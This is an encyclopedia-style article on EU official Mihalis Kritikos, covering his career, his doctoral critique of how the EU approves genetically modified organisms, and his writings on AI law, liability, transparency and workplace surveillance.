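# Mihalis Kritikos: career and writings on EU technology regulation and AI ethics

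## Who is Mihalis Kritikos, and what posts has he held?

Mihalis Kritikos is a Greek lawyer and European Union official who works on the regulation and ethics of new technologies, mostly artificial intelligence (AI) in recent years. He is a policy analyst in the Directorate-General for Research and Innovation (DG RTD) of the European Commission, the EU's executive. Since 1 September 2024 he has also been Secretary of the European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies (EGE), a group of independent experts that advises the Commission. Before returning to the Commission, he advised Members of the European Parliament for some years on the law and ethics of science and technology. He has written two books, one on how the EU approves genetically modified organisms (GMOs) and one on AI surveillance in the workplace.

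The order of Kritikos's posts is hard to establish because most published accounts of his career are short biographies of the kind speakers give to conference organisers, and hardly any are dated. They also share whole sentences, so five biographies that agree on a post count as roughly one source, probably Kritikos himself. The more reliable sources are a thesis, a set of slides, a blog post, a briefing and a notice of appointment, each of which has a date or contains a remark that can be dated. His first name also appears as Michalis, Mihail and Michail, which matters when searching for these documents.

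### Athens, London and Exeter

Kritikos took his law degree at the University of Athens in 1998, according to Martindale's *Mihalis Kritikos*, an entry in a directory of lawyers. It also lists him at the European Association for Environmental Management Education (EAEME) in 1999 and at the University of Athens again in 2001, the year he was admitted to the Athens Bar. TRUST Project's *Mihalis Kritikos*, a biography from his years at the Parliament, gives the two later degrees as a master's in European and international environmental law from Athens and one in environmental management from EAEME. An older biography, *Dr. Mihail Kritikos*, instead lists one degree in EU and international institutional law and the other in environmental law and management.

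His doctorate is the best documented part of his early life. The title page of his thesis, Kritikos (2007), *Institutions and Science in the Authorization of GMO Releases*, is dated December 2007 and names the law department of the London School of Economics and Political Science (LSE). Veerle Heyvaert and Damian Chalmers supervised the thesis. The Greek State Scholarships Foundation paid for the first three years, and the law department supported him with a teaching assistantship and a research studentship. If the scholarship covered only the first three years, he must have started by late 2004. The thesis won a prize for European studies in 2008 and later became his first book.

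He taught EU law and institutions at the LSE for several years and was a lecturer in law at the University of Exeter. According to the older biography, he held both jobs before his first post at the Commission. Later biographies mention "several UK Universities" instead of Exeter, and the LSE is the only British university they name.

### Research ethics at the Commission, the first time

In his first period at DG RTD, Kritikos was a research programme manager in the ethics review service. DG RTD is the Commission department that develops EU research policy and manages the framework programmes, the EU's multi-year research funds. During that period it was called DG Research and ran the seventh programme (FP7, 2007–2013). Karatzas (2010), who headed the ethics review service, wrote in *Ethics Review and the FP7 Ethics Framework* that its staff appointed the expert panels and coordinated the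 checking of proposals that had passed scientific evaluation but raised sensitive ethical issues.

The dates of this first period have to be inferred. Kritikos and Garani-Papadatou, a public health lawyer, presented the procedure to a Greek audience in slides titled *Η ερευνητική ηθική ως αντικείμενο αξιολόγησης από την Ευρωπαϊκή Επιτροπή* (research ethics as an object of evaluation by the European Commission), which list his affiliation as the Ethics Review Sector of DG Research. The slides are undated, but they describe a pilot scheme of ethics audits as expected to begin during 2010 and list guidance notes planned for that year, so they probably date from late 2009 or early 2010. Kritikos had lectured at Exeter before he joined and had finished his thesis only in December 2007, so he most likely arrived in 2008 or 2009. When he left is unknown.

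Kritikos had therefore worked on research ethics before he advised politicians on technology. Some biographies, including those published by the OECD and the Brussels School of Governance, obscure this by leaving out his earlier years at the Commission. They start with his present job at DG RTD and go back to the Parliament, then to a law firm and teaching, which makes him look like a newcomer to research ethics when he left the Parliament.

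### A law firm and a training institute, without dates

Two of Kritikos's posts are undated. He was a senior associate at the international law firm White & Case, in the EU regulatory and environment department of its Brussels office. Martindale lists him there as an associate, not a senior associate, with practice areas that include environmental litigation, climate change, pharmaceuticals and data privacy. He was also a lecturer and project leader at the European Institute of Public Administration (EIPA), which trains civil servants in EU affairs. According to the author's note in his *Ethical AI Surveillance in the Workplace* (2024), his subject there was delegated and implementing acts, the detailed measures that the Commission adopts under powers that EU legislation gives it.

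He probably held both posts between his first period at the Commission and his time at the Parliament, so between about 2010 and 2016. The older biography, written while he was still in the FP7 ethics service, mentions only Exeter and the LSE when describing what he did before joining the Commission. His EIPA work on delegated acts also suggests a later date, because the Lisbon Treaty introduced them into EU law when it took effect in December 2009.

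Neither point is conclusive. A seven-sentence biography can leave out a job at a law firm. The later biographies usually list his former posts in the order Commission, White & Case, British universities, EIPA, LSE. If that list runs backwards in time, he was at the firm and the institute before the Commission. Both posts, plus Exeter, would then have to fall within the two years or so after his thesis, or within the years when he was still writing it. The list looks more like a ranking by importance than a chronology. Either way, it is unclear which of the two posts came first.

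### Adviser at the European Parliament

Kritikos was at the Parliament by 30 June 2016. The earliest dated text that places him there is *How will robots change our lives?* (van Woensel, Kurrer and Kritikos, 2016), published that day on the blog of the European Parliamentary Research Service (EPRS). EPRS, the Parliament's in-house research department, writes briefings and studies for Members and their committees. He worked in its Scientific Foresight Unit, which serves the Panel for the Future of Science and Technology, still known as STOA after its older name, Science and Technology Options Assessment.

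STOA's panel consists of politicians. EPTA, the network of European offices that assess technology for parliaments, lists 24 voting members (an older figure) in its *Comparative Table of Parliamentary TA Institutions*. Eight committees appoint them for renewable terms of two and a half years. A small bureau of Members steers the work, and the secretariat in the Scientific Foresight Unit carries it out. Van Woensel and Joseph (2017), in *Foresight*, date STOA's first foresight experiments to early 2015, so Kritikos joined either at the start of this work or within about eighteen months.

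The 2016 blog post also illustrates what such an adviser does. The Legal Affairs Committee had a working group on robotics, chaired by the Member Mady Delvaux, and it asked STOA for evidence on the ethics of "cyber-physical systems", meaning networked computers, robots and AI that act on the physical world. The resulting study first scanned technical trends and then built scenarios of possible futures up to 2050. The next step was "legal backcasting", which several of Kritikos's biographies list among his specialities. It means working back from the possible futures to the present laws that might need changing. Van Woensel and colleagues expected the resulting legal briefing to be useful to eight committees, and thought the study might help them prepare their opinions on Delvaux's draft report.

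An adviser of this kind has no vote and no administrative role. He sets out problems and options, which Members can take up or ignore. A Commission official works in the institution that normally proposes EU legislation and manages the research budget, and the work can bind people directly. In the FP7 procedure that Garani-Papadatou and Kritikos described, preparation of a research contract could proceed only after the Commission had received the necessary national approvals. The Parliament post gave Kritikos far more freedom to write in his own name about emerging technologies, while the Commission posts have brought him closer to rules that applicants must follow.

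His influence at the Parliament is hard to gauge. According to several biographies, he contributed to drafting more than 15 Parliament reports or resolutions, on subjects including robots, blockchains, precision farming and gene editing. The biographies do not name the texts, and "contributing" could mean anything from writing a paragraph of legal advice to producing a first draft.

He worked there until at least March 2019, when *Artificial Intelligence ante portas* (Kritikos, 2019), a briefing on the law and ethics of AI, came out under his name and the unit's. Sant'Anna School of Advanced Studies, an Italian university that lists him as an affiliate, credits him with four EPRS publications from 2018.

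### Back to DG RTD, and the EGE

He returned to the Commission sometime between March 2019 and September 2024. The earliest dated text that places him back there is a notice of 13 September 2024 from the Hellenic Foundation for European and Foreign Policy, an Athens think tank, which described him as a Commission official (ELIAMEP, 2024). An undated curriculum vitae from the International Hellenic University lists him as a policy analyst in the Ethics and Integrity Sector of DG RTD, with a special emphasis on AI ethics. He had also worked on research ethics for this department under FP7, but by now he focused on AI.

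His appointment at the EGE is the only step in his career with an exact date. ELIAMEP announced in the same notice that he had become the group's Secretary on 1 September 2024 and that no Greek had held the post before. The notice is the only source for both claims, and it is a friendly one, since ELIAMEP counts him among its researchers and was congratulating him. Two other biographies confirm that he holds the post, one at HDR UK, the British health data institute, and one for a Greek conference on AI agents by Boussias Events. Both list it first, alongside the job of policy analyst, so he seems to have added the secretaryship to his existing work.

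The EGE advises the Commission on the ethics of science and new technologies and on their wider effects on society. According to a Commission text reproduced by the Polish Academy of Sciences, the group was founded in 1991, has a 2021 Commission decision as its legal basis, and reports to the Commission's President and to the commissioners as a whole. It has had 15 members, and EU Monitor's *European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies (High Level)* lists DG RTD as the department in charge.

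The Secretary is not one of the group's 15 members. Barbara Prainsack, who chaired the group, described it in her slides as having two pillars, the experts and the secretariat (Prainsack, *European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies*), and ELIAMEP calls Kritikos's role a coordinating one. He is a Commission official working for a body whose value to the Commission lies in its independence. Publications do not always make this distinction clear. A short 2025 chapter in a volume on the Declaration of Helsinki, the World Medical Association's code for medical research, is titled *Commentary from members of the European Group on Ethics (EGE)* and lists Kritikos as first author, ahead of Prainsack and two others. The title does not mean that he sits on the group as an expert or that its opinions are his.

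### Teaching and fellowships

Alongside these posts, Kritikos has held several academic affiliations, most of them part-time and none with reliable dates. The longest seems to be with the Vrije Universiteit Brussel (VUB). While at the Parliament, he was a fellow of its research group on law, science, technology and society. Later biographies list him at the university's Brussels School of Governance, and the workplace book specifies the school's Centre for Digitalisation, Democracy and Innovation.

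He has lectured at the College of Europe, a postgraduate school where many future EU officials study, and was a visiting lecturer at the Academy of European Law during his first period at the Commission. He is a senior research fellow at ELIAMEP for technology law and the governance of AI. He is also connected with the centre on the regulation of robotics and AI at Sant'Anna in Pisa, and teaches on an AI programme at Mines Paris, a French engineering school. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich economies, lists him as a member of its Expert Group on AI Risk and Accountability. OECD's *Mihalis Kritikos* places him in the "government" category, so he appears there as a Commission official and not as an academic.

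### Where the biographies disagree

Sources differ on his title at the Brussels School of Governance. The heading of the school's page, *Mihalis Kritikos*, is "Senior Associate Researcher and Adjunct Professor in Law", but the first line below it has "Senior Associate Fellow". The OECD and Boussias Events shorten this to "Senior Fellow". He can safely be described as a senior associate of the school. "Adjunct professor" may well be correct for a teaching appointment, but only the heading supports it. His title at Sant'Anna also varies. He is a "Visiting Fellow" of its centre in the workplace book and an "affiliated scholar" in ELIAMEP's profile of him.

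Sources differ on how much Kritikos has published. According to ELIAMEP's profile, he has "more than 40" publications on risk regulation and responsible innovation, including the GMO book. Most other biographies give "more than 50", counting only what he wrote at the Parliament. ELIAMEP's total should include that work, so it is either out of date or based on a narrower definition of a publication. Readers can check the count against a list of his publications on the VUB's own platform, which the Brussels School of Governance page points to. Many of the Parliament items are briefings of a few pages, so the number is not comparable to a professor's list of articles.

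Other errors are easier to correct. The author's note in the workplace book lists Routledge as the publisher of the GMO book, but Palgrave Macmillan sells it. HDR UK dates the workplace book to 2023, but the copyright page says 2024. Descriptions of his doctorate have also changed over the years, from EU biotechnology and environmental law when he worked in the FP7 ethics service, to "European Risk Regulation" when he advised the Parliament, to "Technology Law" in later biographies.

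## What did his doctoral research find about how the EU approves genetically modified organisms?

A company that wants to sell a GMO in the EU, such as maize carrying a gene from a bacterium, needs permission. The main law on this is the Deliberate Release Directive, which the EU passed in 1990 and replaced with a stricter version in 2001. In his thesis, Kritikos studied how officials wrote the Directive and applied it up to 2007. He concluded that the Directive was meant to allow for a wide range of views, but that the Commission, which in practice took the final decisions, relied only on the opinions of the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA). This limited who could take part and which arguments counted.

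The thesis is subtitled *The False Promise of Proceduralism*. Proceduralism means regulating by setting out how to reach a decision and whom to consult, without fixing the outcome. It suits subjects on which experts disagree, because it assumes that nobody has a privileged view of the problem. Kritikos was sympathetic to that assumption, but he criticised the EU for adopting the procedures without acting on it.

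He worked within historical institutionalism, a school of political science that explains policies by the organisations that produce them and by early choices that later become hard to reverse. He collected internal Commission drafts, minutes and letters, some from the personal archives of people who had negotiated the law. Between 2004 and 2007 he held thirty semi-structured interviews, which followed a set list of topics but let the answers steer the conversation, and he received about ninety replies to questionnaires sent by email. His respondents included officials of the Commission, EFSA and national authorities, as well as industry and environmental groups. The documents are good evidence for how the law came about, but the interviews are weaker evidence for why officials acted as they did. He chose many interviewees for their position or reputation and quotes most of them without names,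 so a reader cannot tell how typical a remark is.

### From application to approval

The procedure under the Directive runs as follows:

1. The company applies to the national authority of the country where it first wants to sell the product. Its file includes its own assessment of the risks to health and the environment.
2. The national authority examines the file and, if satisfied, sends it on. The other member states receive it, and since 2001 the public has had 30 days to comment on a summary.
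3. Other governments may object, with reasons. If none does, the first country gives its consent and the company may sell the product throughout the EU.
4. If governments maintain their objections, the Commission asks EFSA for a scientific opinion. The 1990 Directive contained no duty to consult scientists, but the Commission consulted its own scientific committees anyway.
5. The Commission drafts a decision and puts it to a committee of member-state officials. If the committee does not support the draft by a qualified majority (a weighted vote), it goes to the Council, where ministers vote.
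6. If the ministers reach no decision within three months, the Commission decides alone. After an approval, the first country issues the formal consent.

A divided Council therefore leaves the decision to the Commission. When Kritikos was writing, at least one government had maintained its objections to every application under the 2001 Directive, so a procedure meant for disputed applications had become the normal one.

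The Directive sets out these steps in detail but does not define "risk", "harm" or "adverse effect". Kritikos traced the gap to a disagreement inside the Commission in the 1980s. The environment department, which led the drafting, thought that releasing a GMO could do irreversible ecological damage and wanted to examine each case before any harm occurred. The research and industry departments saw genetic engineering as a more precise kind of plant breeding. The departments could not agree on what the risks were, so they settled on a procedure and left the main terms undefined. All of them could accept scientific evidence as the test, partly because each expected it to support its own view. One environment official told him that the department had been "far too weak" to get its own way.

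### The case of Bt-176 maize

The first big test came in 1994, when the Swiss company Ciba-Geigy applied in France to sell a maize called Bt-176. The plant produced an insecticide, the Bt toxin, and tolerated a herbicide. It also carried a bacterial gene, left over from the engineering process, for resistance to the antibiotic ampicillin.

France supported the application, and in March 1996 the Commission proposed to approve it. The committee of member states did not back the proposal. In June, thirteen of the fifteen environment ministers opposed it, Spain abstained, and only France was in favour. To stop the proposal, however, the ministers had to adopt a decision, and they did not. The Commission consulted three of its scientific committees, which saw no risk, and announced its approval that December. Bt-176 became the first genetically engineered plant that farmers could both grow and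 sell in the EU.

Governments had two main worries. One was that the ampicillin-resistance gene might pass to bacteria and make infections harder to treat. This was a scientific question on which scientists disagreed. The other was that insects would evolve resistance to the Bt toxin. Ciba-Geigy itself said only that this risk was low for "at least" the first four years of sales. The Commission replied that resistance could "not be considered an adverse environmental effect", because farmers would still have other ways to kill the insects.

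The dispute in that exchange was over whether resistant insects are an environmental harm or a practical problem for farmers. Nobody denied that resistance might develop, and the Directive did not specify how to classify it, so more data on insects could not have settled the dispute. The Commission still presented its choice as a scientific finding, and I think this is the best evidence in the thesis for its main argument.

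After the approval, Austria, Luxembourg and Germany banned the maize under a clause that allowed temporary national bans. The scientific committees rejected Austria's supporting study because it contained no new evidence. France approved the maize for only three years, and in 1998 its highest administrative court halted the approval because nobody had properly assessed the ampicillin gene. That year, a group of governments announced that they would block all new GMO approvals until the rules changed.

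### How EFSA's opinion became the only reason

Bt-176 predates EFSA, so it can only show where the habit came from. The EU set up EFSA in 2002, after the mad cow disease scandal damaged trust in official science. Under the plan, EFSA would assess risks and the Commission would "manage" them by deciding what risk was acceptable in light of social, economic and ethical concerns as well as the science. The Commission had itself opposed giving EFSA the power to decide, arguing that this would weaken democratic accountability.

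According to Kritikos, the Commission then failed to do its own part. EFSA's GMO Panel considered only technical evidence and reported that a product posed no risk. The Commission concluded that there was no risk to manage and approved the product. People could submit social or economic objections, but no one had to answer them at any stage.

He checked this against public comments on 20 applications. People wrote about farmers' dependence on patented seed, the loss of bees that pollinate crops, and the effect on organic dairy farms. The Panel had responded to none of these concerns. One member told him that ethical and socio-economic concerns were "beyond our competencies and capacities". This is a fair defence, since the Panel had no experts on such matters. Kritikos answered that Spain's biosafety commission also had a strictly technical brief and still used public debate. But his own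 account of the plan suggests that most of the blame lies with the Commission, whose job was to consider what the Panel left out.

### His early account of the EGE

The preamble to the 2001 Directive allows member states to take ethical aspects into account. Article 29 provides for advice on general ethical questions, and the preamble names the EGE as a source of that advice. Kritikos later became the EGE's Secretary. Article 31 requires the Commission to report on socio-economic effects. Kritikos wrote that the references to non-scientific matters stood outside the operative parts of the Directive. This is an overstatement, because both articles are operative and he cites them himself. But neither article requires anyone to weigh an ethical objection to a particular product.

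By 2007 the Commission had not carried out the socio-economic assessment or ever asked the EGE for an opinion on releasing GMOs. One Commission official told Kritikos that such releases raised no ethical issues. The EGE could have issued an opinion on its own initiative but had not.

He asked one person from each of the three bodies who should deal with ethical concerns about individual products. The member of EFSA's Panel said the member states and the Commission should, while the Commission official and the EGE member both said EFSA should. These are only three interviews, but they fit the written record, in which nobody had dealt with these concerns.

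Kritikos doubted that the EGE, as it then stood, would have helped much. Most of its members were professors of ethics, and it had no arrangements for consulting the public and no formal way to contribute to decisions on individual products. He feared that it would add a second expert opinion to EFSA's. Quoting other scholars, he warned that a small group of ethics experts could impose the "ethics of the scientific establishment" on countries with different moral traditions. These doubts are in some tension with his criticism of the Commission for ignoring the group. He proposed widening the decision itself to include a "societal assessment" of each product, covering the problem it solves, the alternatives, and its effects on existing farming.

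Norway, which is outside the EU, already had something similar. Its law requires a GMO to benefit the community and contribute to sustainable development. Kritikos cited Norway's ban on six products as an example, but Norway said it banned them because they contained antibiotic-resistance genes, which is an ordinary health concern. A better example is a maize that Norway's biotechnology board refused to approve until it saw evidence of a social benefit.

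### Who supplies the science

Kritikos also argued that EFSA's opinions were less neutral than the Commission assumed. The company seeking approval carries out the risk assessment and supplies the data. EFSA had no laboratories and rarely commissioned outside studies, so it mostly reviewed what companies sent. Most national authorities had one or two people to check the files, and Czech officials described one application that filled about twelve thick volumes.

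He concluded that stricter data requirements, which should make approvals safer, also make research more expensive. Small firms and public institutes then drop out, and regulators find it harder to check what the remaining large companies submit. Five companies already accounted for about 93% of the world market in GM seed.

He had a related worry about field trials, the test plantings companies carry out before applying. Their results depend on where and for how long the crop grows and on what the company chooses to measure. A short trial in one region may reveal little about slow or cumulative effects elsewhere. EFSA also relied on "familiarity", which means judging a GM plant by its likeness to a well-known conventional crop. Kritikos accepted that regulators need such assumptions, but he objected that EFSA presented the results as objective and did not acknowledge the assumptions or the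 gaps in knowledge behind them.

This shows that companies had the opportunity to bias the evidence, but not that they did so or that any approved crop was unsafe. The problem also needs a different remedy from his complaint about ethics. If EFSA cannot check what companies tell it, it needs more scientists and independent studies, and inviting more people to comment would not help.

### The case for a single scientific authority

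Kritikos accepted that scientific evidence has a privileged place in a law about safety, and he did not want to replace it with public opinion. The disagreement is over whether anything else should be able to change an approval decision, and there are good reasons to be cautious about allowing that.

The EU is a single market, so a GMO approved in one country can be sold in all the others. Before EFSA, each government applied its own idea of risk. One Commission specialist spoke of "15 member states with 15 scientific cultures". A single authority gives companies one standard to meet and makes it harder for a government to protect its farmers from competition by claiming an ethical motive. Trade law also limits what governments can do. In 2006 a World Trade Organization panel ruled against several national GMO bans because no adequate risk assessment supported them.

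A fuller hearing also seems unlikely to have produced agreement. Austrian officials told Kritikos that 90 per cent of Austrians did not want GMOs in food and farming. People who hold that view may not accept an approval just because someone has listened to them first. Kritikos tended to treat continued opposition as a sign that the procedure had excluded people, but some opponents may simply not have wanted GMOs.

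A single authority did not bring agreement either, which is the weak point in the case for having one. Governments kept objecting after EFSA gave its opinions. EFSA can say how likely insects are to become resistant, but someone else has to decide whether that matters, and Kritikos was right that the Commission avoided saying openly that it was making this choice.

### The book, and the law since

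The thesis won the 2008 prize from UACES, an academic association for European studies, and another from EPEES, its Greek counterpart. Palgrave Macmillan published it as *EU Policy-Making on GMOs* in November 2017, though the book is dated 2018. Lieberman (2020) reviewed the book in *EU Policy Making on GMOs*, calling it "a pleasure to read" and most valuable for its analysis of how the EU uses scientific advice. She noted that the text "has not been updated" since the doctorate, but thought this did little harm because the law had hardly changed and the unofficial moratorium was still in place.

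That is too generous, because the Commission had resumed approvals in 2004. The EU has since approved dozens of GM crops for import, although its farmers grow very few. The law had also changed on the point the book is about. Since 2015, Directive 2015/412 has allowed member states to restrict or ban the cultivation of an approved GMO on grounds such as land use, farm policy or socio-economic impact. More than half of them used the new rules within the year.

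This addresses part of his complaint. Maltese officials had told Kritikos that GM crops could not work on the island's small terraced plots, which have many owners and stone walls between them. That objection carried no weight under the old rules, but it could now justify a ban. The change covers only cultivation, so a country cannot use it to keep out imported GM food or animal feed. A national ban also may not conflict with EFSA's environmental risk assessment. EU-wide decisions still follow the old procedure. Governments can now opt out of the result, but Kritikos wanted their reasons to count before the Commission decided.

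In 2018 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the GMO rules also cover gene-edited plants, whose DNA breeders change without necessarily adding genes from another species. In December 2025 negotiators for the Parliament and the Council provisionally agreed that most of these rules would no longer apply to gene-edited plants that conventional breeding could also have produced. The exemption would not cover plants that tolerate herbicides or produce a known insecticide, so a maize with the traits of Bt-176 would still need approval as a GMO.

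## What did he write about AI for the European Parliament, and in the book that followed?

Kritikos's main text on AI while at the Parliament was *Artificial Intelligence ante portas* ("at the gates"), a seven-page briefing from March 2019. In it he argued that AI needed a comprehensive set of rules and described what they might contain, two years before the Commission proposed the AI Act. He also managed a study of workplace surveillance that Phoebe Moore, of the University of Leicester, wrote for STOA, the Parliament's technology panel. His second book follows on from her study and proposes 40 ways to control how employers use AI to monitor their staff.

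### What he wrote and what he managed

STOA's analysts worked on four main kinds of product:

- Briefings explain a subject to Members in a few pages. STOA published three on AI in March 2019, and Kritikos wrote the one on law and ethics.
- "What if" notes are shorter and take up a single possible development. *What if algorithms could abide by ethical principles?* came out in November 2018.
- Workshops bring Members together with outside speakers. STOA and the Parliament's civil liberties committee held one on AI and human rights on 20 March 2019.
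- Studies are long reports by outside experts, with an analyst as manager. Moore's study came out in December 2020.

Only the briefings and notes are the analysts' own work. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Repository* (2021) lists eleven "What if" notes on AI without naming authors, so it doesn't show how many Kritikos wrote.

He wrote about the human rights workshop twice. The day before it, in *Is artificial intelligence a human rights issue?* (Kritikos, 2019), he asked whether the EU needed binding rules on AI and compulsory human rights impact assessments. Afterwards, in *Does artificial intelligence threaten human rights?* (Kritikos, 2019), he reported that the panellists wanted binding rules instead of "soft law", meaning guidelines and codes without legal force. One of them, Silkie Carlo of the campaign group Big Brother Watch, said flaws in the facial recognition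 used by British police could mislead officers, especially about women and minorities. Kritikos himself still wanted soft law alongside legislation in the briefing he published that same month.

### Defining AI, and robots as legal persons

A law on AI has to specify what it covers, and in 2019 no definition had general support. Kritikos found the existing ones too broad or too closely tied to one sector. He suggested a definition that names no technique and relies on criteria such as what a system does and how autonomously. If no definition could cover every use, he wanted laws that are easy to change. The EU could let the Commission update the details through delegated acts, add "sunset clauses" that make a rule expire unless lawmakers renew it, or pass experimental legislation.

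He did not discuss the drawbacks of these fallbacks. Companies that plan products years ahead need to know which rules will apply, and delegated acts move choices from elected politicians to the Commission. His thesis on GMOs had criticised the Commission for presenting political choices as technical ones, so he had reason to be wary of giving it more of them.

The briefing also covers legal personhood for robots. A legal person can own property, owe money and appear in court, and companies already have this status. In 2017 the Parliament had suggested that the most advanced robots might one day become "electronic persons" responsible for the damage they cause. When a self-learning machine does something nobody foresaw, it can be hard to trace the harm to a human decision. Kritikos saw one attraction in making the robot itself responsible, because it would then be clear who was liable. It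 would also limit what the owner has to pay.

He countered that robots do not meet the traditional criteria for personhood, and quoted an open letter in which experts blamed the idea on "an overvaluation of the actual capabilities of even the most advanced robots". A practical objection is that a robot has no money, so a victim could collect only if someone had paid into an insurance scheme or fund for it, and such a scheme could pay victims without making the robot a person. Kritikos never rejected personhood outright, but he concluded that organisations using AI must remain legally responsible for any damage, which leaves little reason to grant robots personhood.

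### Why publishing the code is not enough

Kritikos pointed out that publishing an algorithm's code, as transparency campaigners often ask companies to do, does not show whether an organisation used that algorithm in a given decision, or whether the algorithm behaved as its programmers intended.

Even if a bank publishes the code of its lending software, a rejected applicant cannot tell whether the bank ran that version, which data it was trained on, or whether an employee overrode the result. With machine learning, the applicant learns even less from the code, because much of a system's behaviour comes from its training data.

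Kritikos therefore preferred a right to an explanation of the individual decision. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already entitled people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in some automated decisions. He wanted to add source code audits and a "black box" in advanced robots that would record every transaction and the logic behind it. He noted that companies might refuse all of this by invoking trade secrets, which EU law also protects.

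The recorder is practical for inputs, outputs and times, but recording the logic is much harder. Kritikos wrote that it must "always be possible" to put an AI system's computations into a form people can understand. Researchers can do this only in part for today's large neural networks. Systems can produce a readable reason for a decision, but it may not be the real one. His point about code also applies to these explanations, which need checking against what the system did.

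### Who pays for the damage

Kritikos expected AI to strain the law of civil liability, which decides who compensates a victim. He asked whether people who carry out a harmful plan proposed by an AI system should pay for the damage, or whether the manufacturer should. He wanted rules that clearly divide responsibility among designers, manufacturers, service providers and users. For funding, he referred to the Parliament's 2017 ideas of compulsory insurance and a compensation fund.

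He treated the unpredictability of AI as a problem for every existing theory of liability, which goes too far. It is a serious problem for negligence, where the victim must show that someone failed to take reasonable care. It matters less under strict liability, where the victim need not show carelessness. The harder task is to prove that the system caused the harm, which depends on the records and explanations he had asked for.

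### Impact assessments and ethics by design

Kritikos proposed algorithmic impact assessments, in which an organisation works out whom a system might harm, and how, before using it, and audits of how the system works in practice. He wrote that both "may need to become a legal requirement", and a few paragraphs later that they "need to become essential aspects" of controlling AI. He did not specify who should carry them out, who should see the results, or what should happen to a system that fails. Whether an assessment protects anyone depends on those details, as he knew from GMO approvals, where companies supplied the evidence.

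He also supported ethics by design, which means building ethical requirements into a technology as it is developed. His model was the charter in the Parliament's 2017 resolution on robotics, which contains a code of conduct for engineers, a code for research ethics committees, and "licences" setting out the duties of designers and users. He praised the charter as a "process-based architecture", which is surprising because his thesis was about the false promise of proceduralism. But he went beyond process by proposing new rights to refuse profiling, to avoid being measured, and to have meaningful human contact, for example when a robot provides care.

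Someone has to choose the values that designers build in. At the end of the briefing, Kritikos suggested that a new "social contract" on innovation could draw attention to the limits of ethical expertise that "claims to represent the entirety of societal concerns". Ethicists may reason well about fairness, but they are unelected. He had raised the same worry about the EGE in his thesis. In the briefing he gave it half a sentence and did not apply it to the Commission's expert group on AI, whose draft guidelines he had just summarised with approval. He described the group's 52 members as coming mostly from universities and industry.

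### The briefing and the AI Act

In October 2020 the European Parliament's Legal Affairs Committee asked the Commission to propose a law on the ethics of AI. The preamble to the Parliament's *Report with recommendations to the Commission on a framework of ethical aspects* (2020) cites the briefing, along with four other STOA publications. The report also calls for a regulatory framework with ethics by design, but the Parliament had already asked for this in a February 2019 resolution, which Kritikos cited in the briefing. The citation shows that the committee knew of his work, but not that he influenced the report.

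The EU adopted the AI Act in 2024. Apart from outright bans, its strictest rules apply to "high-risk" systems, such as AI for hiring, credit scoring or policing. Several of Kritikos's proposals have counterparts in EU law, usually narrower ones.

| Kritikos's proposal in 2019 | EU law since then |
|---|---|
| A broad definition that does not depend on a particular technique | Article 3 of the AI Act covers machine-based systems that operate with some autonomy and infer from their inputs how to produce outputs |
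| A right to an explanation | Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of the AI's role and the main elements of the decision, for most high-risk uses with serious effects on them |
| A "black box" recorder | Article 12 requires high-risk systems to log events automatically, but not to record their reasoning |
| Compulsory impact assessments | Article 27 requires them from public bodies, private providers of public services, and firms using AI for credit scoring or to price life and health insurance |
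| A liability regime for AI | The EU has no special regime, but its general law on defective products now covers software |

Compulsory outside audits are mostly missing. Developers of most high-risk systems check their own compliance before selling them.

On liability, the law fell furthest short of what he wanted. In September 2022 the Commission proposed an AI liability directive. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presume that a company's fault had led to the AI's harmful output. In February 2025 the Commission said it saw no prospect of agreement and would withdraw the proposal, which it did later that year. Under the revised Product Liability Directive of 2024, manufacturers must pay for injuries, property damage and lost data that defective software causes, even if they were not careless. But someone denied a job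 by a biased hiring system has to rely on other laws, such as those against discrimination.

The similarities do not prove influence. By 2019 many officials and academics shared these ideas, and the Act's definition of AI closely follows the OECD's.

### Moore's study of workplace surveillance

Lina Gálvez Muñoz, a Spanish MEP, proposed the workplace study. The title page of *Data subjects, digital surveillance, AI and the future of work* (Moore, 2020) lists Moore as the author and Kritikos as the administrator responsible. Moore compared the law in ten countries and interviewed people in nine jobs, including a dentist, a financial analyst and call centre workers. Content moderators and "AI trainers" were under the closest surveillance and the most psychological strain.

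Moore accepted that employers need some personal data, for example to pay wages and record absences. Her objection was to relying on consent. An employee who fears losing a job cannot freely refuse monitoring, so individual consent means little, and she wanted workers to decide collectively. The accompanying options brief, the European Parliamentary Research Service's *Data subjects, digital surveillance, AI and the future of work* (2020), sets out how this would work:

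1. A union representative and the company's data protection officer negotiate whether the monitoring is necessary and proportionate.
2. They choose the tools together and plan how to introduce them.
3. They assess the risks to workers' data.
4. They run the system jointly, with regular checks and adjustments.

The union representative would have the same authority to make decisions as the data protection officer, and the negotiators could decide against any tracking. Moore also wanted every member state to adopt co-determination, under which workers sit on company boards. The brief lists eight countries without it, including Italy and Belgium.

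Kritikos presented the study on the Parliament's research blog in *Workplace monitoring in the era of artificial intelligence* (Kritikos, 2020), where he praised its "methodological rigour" and reported a "rapid increase" in employees' stress and anxiety. He had managed the study, so his praise was not independent. Interviews in nine jobs can show how workers experience monitoring but cannot measure an increase in stress.

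### Forty options for the workplace

Kritikos wrote *Ethical AI Surveillance in the Workplace* as a follow-up to Moore's study, to turn her general suggestions into detailed requirements. The publisher, Emerald, released it in December 2023. He accepted that surveillance can expose dishonest workers but thought its effect on honest ones "less positive". Most of the 40 options get only about two pages each, and he sorted them into three groups:

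- Fourteen legal options include a law on workplace monitoring, a right to disconnect from work, and protection for whistleblowers.
- Ten governance options include a code of conduct, an ombudsman, an oversight body and audits of workplace algorithms.
- Sixteen ethics options include human oversight, ethics by design, supervised testing, and treating workplace monitoring as high-risk.

The groups overlap. Appeal and redress is listed as an ethics option, although workers would need a law to enforce it. In his introduction to the book, series editor Ron Iphofen wrote that there is "little that is 'optional'" about the options, because some depend on others. This makes it harder to choose individual options from the book, and a government with limited money would want to know which measures to take first.

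Parts of the book were also out of date when it appeared. In his introduction Kritikos called the Commission's legislative proposal on AI "upcoming", but the Commission had published it in April 2021. That proposal already classed AI for monitoring and evaluating workers as high-risk, the classification proposed in option 32.

The first option is to strengthen collective agreements. Employers would have to consult unions or other employee representatives before introducing new monitoring, and discuss its methods, purpose and duration. Kritikos argued that workers' rights to see their data and contest automated decisions are essential but not enough, because the technology is too complex for a worker to deal with alone. He also wanted a broader definition of "employee", which could cover people who work without a standard contract.

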